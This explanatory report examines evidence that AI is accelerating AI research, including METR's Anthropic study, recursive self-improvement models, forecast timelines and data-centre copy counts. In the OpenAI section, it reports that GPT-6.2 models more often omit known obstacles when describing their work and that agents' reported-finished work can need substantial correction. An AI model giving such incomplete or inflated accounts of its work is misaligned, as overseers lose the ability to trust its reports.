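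Todd had listed three reasons to be cautious about that jump: one model has little effect on a long trend, Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might simply have caught up, and Mythos may have used an unusually large increase in computing power that the company could not keep repeating. METR later examined several newer models and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) did not explain the acceleration, but it did not rule out that Anthropic was catching up.

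The figure also depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes two explanations that METR offered for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier models might have been better than their scores showed, which would make recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic might tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

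The first explanation would considerably weaken the case for an industry-wide doubling. If the whole industry's pace has doubled, public models should also start improving faster as companies release their newer systems. By September 2027, Epoch's best score would be about 182 on the existing trend and about 197 at twice that rate.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly helped people with their research and rarely made fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

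The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run an experiment.

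People can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a good reason to prefer measured output to people's impressions.

METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas, and found no evidence of a serious one. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail, and it said it was not confident in the conclusion. Even without such an obstacle, whether faster research would lead to further speed-ups depends on how much extra progress each increase in research effort brings.

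The redactions are the study's largest weakness. Its agreement with METR let Anthropic remove anything not already public from the full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

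METR said it might be overestimating the acceleration, because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It said it might also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### What the companies measure themselves

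Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious. Its August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, according to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, also without claiming a doubling.

These statements may be compatible with METR's result, because the pace of progress can double without AI causing all of the increase. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

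The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra said the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed by November. Sam McCandlish promised in his reply to METR that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly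 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply in full.

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though its own models made the ratings. thezvi quotes Todd extrapolating the trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. This would require the remaining work to be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter, but companies tend to automate the easiest work first.

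OpenAI's figures in *Research acceleration* are easier to interpret. They show how often its agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by how long OpenAI estimated the tasks would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the tasks take people about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's curve converts these success rates into a 50% time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The doubling time is then about five months, close to the estimates from METR's tasks, but the horizon is far shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR found for Mythos Preview in March. Two success rates are very little data for fitting a curve, and OpenAI did not time people doing the work. Still, the gap is what one would expect if agents do worse on everyday research than on tidy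 test problems.

Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work they report as finished can need substantial correction.

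OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. When OpenAI asked how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. When it asked separately about headcount, the median answer was 40%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with that rating, which the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined High as helping each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model could do that and still be well short of a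 superhuman AI researcher. The card also reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, which makes their reports of success less trustworthy.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned on 22 November that AI could greatly speed up the development of its successors as early as 2027, and that methods for understanding and monitoring models might not keep up, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

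### Are language models the wrong path?

All these trends could flatten if current models lack something that more training cannot supply. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have argued for years that the models have this limitation.

One of LeCun's arguments is that a language model's answer is more likely to go wrong the longer it gets, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of sending the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, that probability is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and below 0.01% for 10,000.

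The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. That was roughly true of early chatbots, but current agents run their code, read the error messages and try again. They could hardly complete half of a set of 16-hour tasks if every small error made them fail, so this argument is much weaker now.

LeCun's other main argument is that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain around two megabytes a second, the child has received about 100 trillion bytes of visual data. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large model, and it contains much more information about how objects move. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes systems that learn to predict what will happen in a scene and use those predictions to plan. The argument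 matters most for robots, and the results in programming and mathematics barely test it.

Marcus's central complaint is that neural networks generalise poorly. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) argued that they need enormous amounts of data and fail on cases too unlike their training, and recommended combining them with software that follows explicit rules. The title of his 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was wrong if it meant that progress was about to stall, since the time horizon has grown more than 250-fold since GPT-4.

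His complaint about generalisation has held up better. Progress has been fastest on tasks whose answers a program can check, and Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML's unusual problems. OpenAI's agents remain weak at planning experiments, where it often takes weeks to learn whether a choice was good.

The systems have also moved some way towards what Marcus recommended. Agents now write and run programs, and some write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. thezvi mentions a claim that Claude was used to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Marcus has counted combinations of neural networks and rule-based tools as support for his view. It is hard to say who was right about language models, because the best systems of 2026 are no longer language models alone.

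The late-2020s forecasts depend more on whether progress spreads from checkable tasks to work that requires judgement over months than on what the method is called. A superintelligent system has to outperform the best people in practically every field, so a lasting weakness in that kind of work would rule it out, however quickly scores in programming and mathematics rise.

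## Could AI that improves AI reach superintelligence within a year or two?

If recent trends continue, AI will be able to do months of a skilled person's work by the late 2020s. Progress would have to be much faster than those trends for AI to reach superintelligence in 2027 or 2028. Forecasters who expect this usually rely on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

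Researchers often call the loop recursive self-improvement once it runs without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that it has not happened yet and is "not inevitable". The definition doesn't require progress to speed up. A company could hand all its research to AI and still find that each improvement took longer than the last. Good, however, wrote in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

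### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company has an AI that can do everything its researchers do, and enough chips to run 100,000 copies. The copies look for ways to get the same performance from less computing power, such as a better training method or code that leaves fewer chips idle. When they have found enough improvements to double the software's efficiency, the company trains a new model that uses them. The same chips can now do the work of 200,000 of the original copies, and the new model starts looking for the next doubling.

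The next doubling will probably be harder, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If it takes three times as much work and the workforce has only doubled, progress slows down. If it takes one and a half times as much work, progress speeds up.

In this version of the loop, AI improves through better software alone, and the company buys no more chips. Forecasters pay special attention to it because data centres and chip factories take years to build, while software can change in weeks.

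### The mathematics

Write A for software efficiency and C for all the research done so far. The simplest model has two equations:

A = C^r

dC/dt = A

In the first equation, r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In the second, the speed of research is proportional to efficiency, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers.

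To double A, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 13 months |
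| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 18 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a relationship in which each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten doublings of efficiency would then add 45 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. At the recent rate of 15 points a year, that is about three years of progress.

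So even if r is 2, the loop would fit three years of ordinary progress into 13 months, which might not be enough to produce a superintelligence.

The starting speed matters too. If the first doubling took one month instead of four, ten doublings would take 10 months at r = 1 and about four and a half years at r = 0.7. Progress can therefore be very fast for a while even as it slows.

When r is above 1, the formula eventually gives impossible answers. At r = 2, it gives infinitely many doublings within 14 months. No program can be infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall at some point, but the model cannot show when.

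### Estimates of r

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Daniel Eth and Davidson had argued earlier that year that r could plausibly be above 1. Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software are roughly 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program, and 1.4 for image recognition.

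These ranges are wide because nobody outside the companies can measure the inputs well. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect published figures for both. Language models' software efficiency is estimated to grow 1.5-fold to threefold a year for the first stage of training alone, and 3.5-fold to tenfold for the whole process. For effort, staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and computing power about 3.3-fold.

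If staff account for a third of research spending and chips for the rest, total effort has grown about threefold a year. If efficiency has also grown threefold a year, r is 1, and if efficiency has grown more slowly, r is below 1. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, r is about 2.1. Both efficiency growth rates come from serious researchers. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months at the threefold rate and about 13 months at the tenfold rate.

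Another problem with using any of these figures for the loop is that they come from years when companies were adding both researchers and chips, while the loop adds only researchers.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. They would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments.

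To include this in the equations, suppose 1% more research labour, with the same chips, speeds up research by only s%. The second equation becomes dC/dt = A^s, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1.

If companies divide their budgets sensibly, s should be close to labour's share of research spending. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If s is a third, r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Even with r at 2, ten doublings would take about six years instead of 13 months.

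Defenders of the fast loop reply that better researchers would waste less computing power because they could design smaller experiments, abandon failures early and catch bugs before they ruin week-long runs. Defenders also point out that about half of the growth in effective computing power since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But companies made those improvements while their supply of chips was growing quickly, so the record doesn't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

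The *AI 2027* scenario already allows for some bottlenecks and for the limited value of yet more programming. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, has a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without that workforce.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. One of their models suggested that it could do so readily, but the other, which accounted for experiments growing along with the leading AI models, suggested that it could not. Both researchers later helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls these findings inconclusive.

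The supply of chips will not stay fixed. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and these speed up research again. This second loop makes a long acceleration more plausible, but it is slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has made the best-known attempt to forecast when the feedback loop could lead to superintelligence. It has changed its forecasts four times since *AI 2027*.

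| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario with superintelligence around the end of 2027; most of the authors' medians were later |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031; superintelligence in July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
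| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander put Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion at 2028 and other team members' medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about four out of five possible futures would be slower.

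In December 2025 the project released a new model that simulates AI taking over programming, then research taste, and then rapidly improving itself. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports that the model's typical dates were about four years later than the scenario's. Kokotajlo said that events were moving "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gives his revised estimate as around 2030.

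一色 attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, but the project itself attributed it mainly to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming.

The dates then began to move earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

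The August forecast added a simpler method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the speed-up that AI gives programmers "uplift", so programmers with an uplift of 2 work twice as fast. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

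Other reasonable inputs give quite different dates. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which moves the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study of programmers, as something like a lower bound. Starting from that uplift and keeping the five-month doubling time moves the date to spring 2030.

### The November 2026 update

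By November, METR had reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to this speed-up made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If labour contributes a third of research effort, speeding up overall progress that much takes about five times as much labour.

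They used six methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research of each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
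| Davidson's simplified model of the feedback loop | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only those simulations from the project's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't assume that automation will speed progress up any further, so the date for a superhuman AI researcher depends less on r than one might expect. The feedback loop matters more when forecasters estimate how quickly automated researchers could then produce an AI better than all human experts.

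In Davidson's model, AI reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can keep accelerating progress. Whether they can is the point in dispute, and the model's result can't help settle it because the result depends on that assumption.

The last method gives the earliest date and deserves the most suspicion. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The method keeps only the simulations that reached that speed-up, which are the most extreme ones. If METR's estimate is too high, which METR considers quite possible, these are the wrong simulations to keep. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later.

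They acknowledge that their model was wrong and say they could not reach strong conclusions about why. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use information from the same company.

Between December 2025 and November 2026, the project went from expecting top-expert-dominating AI in the 2030s to seeing a good chance of it within about a year. Much of the movement in both directions came from changes in its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. The project lowered that estimate in December and raised it after METR's report. Because improvements compound in the models, a modest change in such an estimate can move the final date by years.

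The project had always given wide ranges. In August, Lifland's central 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so his November forecast was near the early end of that range. But his median had changed considerably in three months, and the new one could change just as quickly.

All the November dates apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. On the same condition, even thezvi, who is less confident about 2027, would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

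### Research that is hard to check

The loop of AI improving AI depends on AI taking over all the important parts of research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and cannot do it any faster, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold, however capable the AI becomes.

Some parts of AI research are much easier to automate than others. An AI can rewrite the code that runs on a chip and test within seconds whether the new version is faster. A new model design might do well in small tests but fail at full size, after weeks of work and at enormous cost. Even if AI speeds up the work that can be tested quickly, these slow, expensive tests may still hold back progress.

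Cunningham and colleagues show how this can end an acceleration. In their example, training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Further improvements to the same process would achieve almost nothing, and progress would have come in what they call a "growth spurt".

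They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become superhuman at optimising AI software without becoming superhuman at medicine or law. Such an AI would fall well short of superintelligence as Good and Bostrom defined it.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses the companies' own data to argue that full automation is further away than the forecasts imply. Naam calculates that the longest real research tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Time horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as his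 figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

Naam concedes that gaps this large can close quickly if progress is exponential. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take roughly two years at the five-month doubling time implied by OpenAI's success rates. But he argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has been growing much more slowly than the forecasts require. His growth figures cover only June to October, a short period from which to project several years.

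Naam wrote after METR's study of Anthropic, and their findings are compatible. METR concluded that AI had sped up research mainly by helping people, which it can do even if it cannot work alone for long. An assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes might still double a good researcher's output, but it could not do the research by itself. The present acceleration is therefore limited evidence that full automation is near.

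Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend on staff and experiments. Imas and Garicano do not establish how much AI contributed. If AI's contribution was well below METR's tentative 80%, the November forecasts started from too high a number.

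### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Fast progress alone does not show that the loop can sustain an acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a measure similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development, and below 1 the effect fades. A company could pass that threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, or improve its models rapidly for other reasons without passing it.

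Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that each point had actually raised productivity by around 9% since coding agents arrived, which was not yet enough.

They published this in September 2026, before METR's study of Anthropic, and noted that the 9% seemed to be rising. Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's findings that each new point on the index had begun to bring a larger gain in research speed. In a July note on an earlier version of the paper (METR, 2026), Cunningham and Whitfill called their estimates a very loose first draft and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

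The 15% threshold also depends heavily on r, which it takes to be about 1. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year and r is about 2.1, the threshold falls to roughly 7%, and a 9% gain is already enough. But the 9% figure could overstate the speedup to research, because engineers were reporting on their own productivity. If labour contributes only a third of research effort, a 9% gain for engineers speeds up research by about 3%.

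Past improvements may also be a poor guide to later ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples from the lower branches. It may fill many baskets on its first day but very few on its second, until somebody builds a taller robot. Part of the recent surge could come from agents clearing a backlog of easy improvements that people never had time to make. Some improvements also have a firm limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double in speed.

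Training time also limits how fast AI can improve AI. A better training method helps the automated researchers only after the company has trained a new model with it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, which made the fastest outcomes less likely. If each training run takes two months, a company can complete at most six rounds of improvement in a year, so each round would have to bring a large gain.

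Superintelligence within a year or two of full automation is therefore possible on the published numbers, but only if r is well above 1 and computing power matters less than companies' spending suggests. The companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how quickly their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the agents' share.

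## How many copies could the data centres run?

Training an AI model uses a huge number of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model (inference) takes far less computing per answer than training it, so the same chips can then run a great many copies.

The number of copies matters as much as how good each one is. A single copy of a superintelligent program could make a breakthrough in one laboratory, but it could not check every hospital scan in a country or test 10,000 drug designs in a month. The feedback loop in AI research also needs a large automated workforce. But copies of one model share the same training and therefore the same blind spots, so a million of them would probably find fewer new ideas than a million scientists who had learned different things.

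### Counting the copies

A simple formula gives the number:

copies = (N × F × u) / (c × s)

In the numerator, N is the number of chips, F is the number of operations each can do per second, and u is the share of that capacity in use. In the denominator, c is the number of operations the model needs to produce one token, and s is the number of tokens per second needed to match one person at work. A "copy" means enough computing power to replace one working person, which might take several runs of the model at once.

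Analysts measure a data centre's computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, has 1.11 million H100e on 946 megawatts, and that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has 818,000 on 1,037 megawatts. A site with one gigawatt of power for its computers would therefore have roughly one million H100e.

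The other inputs come from Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), who published *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* at Epoch AI. They assumed that chips achieve 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed during inference, and that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so the second range is a guess. With 15% and 300 billion, the site produces:

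(10^6 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.15) / (3 × 10^11) = 10^9 tokens per second

It is harder to say how many of those billion tokens replace one person. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which is 28 to 280 tokens for every second of human work. The table shows how many copies one gigawatt could run at each rate, and how that number falls if a more capable model needs more computing per token.

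| Tokens per second to match a person | GPT-5's computing per token | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (human thinking speed) | 120 million | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| 28 (software tasks, low) | 36 million | 3.6 million | 360,000 |
| 280 (software tasks, high) | 3.6 million | 360,000 | 36,000 |

Estimates range from the population of a small town to that of a large country, and most of the uncertainty is about the model rather than the chips. *Counting AGIs* collects older estimates within the same range, including Tom Davidson's of 30 million copies of GPT-6 and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's of perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents".

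Denain and his colleagues reached a lower figure for OpenAI's actual chips in 2025. They estimated that the company used about 480,000 H100e for inference and produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. They got 80 million workers when they divided that output by human thinking speed, and 2.4 to 24 million when they divided it by the token counts from software tasks. Their combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Each worker in their count works eight hours a day, so 7 million workers is equivalent to about 2.3 million copies running around the clock.

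Two other methods give smaller numbers. If a human brain does 10^15 operations a second, as some researchers assume, the same chips equal only about 100,000 people. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, started from prices and estimated that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. A one-gigawatt site would then replace about 2 million experts at a time. The two higher estimates and Milkweed's apply only to tasks that models can already do.

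### Memory and long contexts

Chips often have to wait for data, although the formula treats computing speed as the main constraint. To produce each token, they must read the model's numbers from memory. For Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model that scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch's index, that is 500 gigabytes. One reading can serve hundreds of copies at once, which keeps the amount of reading per copy low.

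Each copy also needs its own record of the text it has read and written so far, called the KV cache, and the chips must read each copy's cache separately. Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of text and about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. Longer texts also take more arithmetic, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the effect for every GB200 and GB300 chip that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It adjusted its calculations to match 111 real test runs.

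| Text the model works with | Output from all these chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

The longest context cuts output fortyfold. The same drop at the one-gigawatt site would reduce 36 million copies to 900,000. Coding agents typically work with about 25,000 tokens, but long sessions can reach several hundred thousand, and a superintelligence midway through a six-month project would presumably need a long context too.

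This may overstate the problem for agents, because the calculation assumes that the model rereads the whole text for each request. An agent that keeps its cache between steps avoids much of that work. But the cache takes up memory, and a rack of 72 GB200 chips has room for fewer than 3,000 caches of the largest size. Chip designers are responding, and according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

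### Testing Altman's claim about 2028

Altman suggested that data centres could hold more than half of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. Checking this requires an estimate of how many chips there will be. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at about 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, it will reach about 250 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028.

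The table shows the formula's results for those chips if all of them run models. In the rows for completed work, each copy counts as three workers, because it runs 24 hours a day and a worker does eight.

| Meaning of "capacity" | Data centres | People | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computation | 5 × 10^23 operations per second | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Amount of thinking, in tokens | 30 billion copies | 8 billion people | Yes |
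| Completed work, at GPT-5's computing per token | 3–27 billion workers | 1 billion knowledge workers | Yes |
| Completed work, at 100 times as much | 27–270 million workers | 1 billion knowledge workers | No |

The first row uses the same figure for the brain as before, and the number of knowledge workers is Milkweed's estimate. Altman is right only if "capacity" means the amount of mental work that models can do using roughly as much computing power as GPT-5. In that sense he may already be right, because the world probably has about 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, enough for between 400 million and 4 billion such AI workers.

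The claim may have come true two years early without anyone having built a superintelligence, so it is poor evidence that one is coming. If capacity means the ability to solve the hardest problems, we can't test the claim by adding up workers.

### Fifty million geniuses

*Country of geniuses in a data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said in its headline that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Fortune (2026) later called this Anthropic's warning. The 50 million figure comes from a thought experiment by Amodei. His claim about hardware was only that the clusters expected by about 2027 could run millions of copies.

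One gigawatt would be more than enough to run 50 million copies at human thinking speed if each needed no more computing per token than GPT-5. At ten times human speed, the low end of the range Amodei gives, the copies would produce about 4.2 billion tokens a second and need just over four gigawatts. If each copy also needed ten times as much computing per token as GPT-5, they would need about 42 gigawatts.

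That is probably more than all the world's AI data centres have today. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. It estimates that its data cover about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, which suggests a total of roughly 34 gigawatts. The interval around the 46% is wide, from 30% to 79%.

Amodei's own claim is much easier to meet. One million copies at ten times human speed would need only a twelfth of a one-gigawatt site if each token took as much computing as GPT-5's, and most of the site if each took ten times as much. Speed may be more of a problem than numbers. In May 2026 the leading models produced about 30 to 60 tokens a second for each user, four to seven times human thinking speed. Operators can make each copy faster by running fewer copies on the same chips.

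### What companies are building

The largest sites will roughly double in power capacity by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The chip counts for finished sites come from Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which also uses Epoch's data. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

| Site | Megawatts, November 2026 | Megawatts when complete | H100e when complete | Expected |
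|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 | 4.5 million | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | – | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | – | 1,750 | 5.1 million | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | – | 1,632 | 4.1 million | 2028 |
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,531 | – | 2027 |

Epoch expects about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Computing power will grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more computation per watt. Once finished, the three sites with chip counts would average about 2.5 million H100e per gigawatt, compared with about one million now.

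Musk has a much bigger target. In autumn 2026 he said he was "highly confident" that SpaceX could build 10 gigawatts of data centres in 2027 alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis considered this feasible if construction, power, permits and chip supply all go unusually well. It estimates that about 3.6 gigawatts are already under construction, according to Barrientos in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power*.

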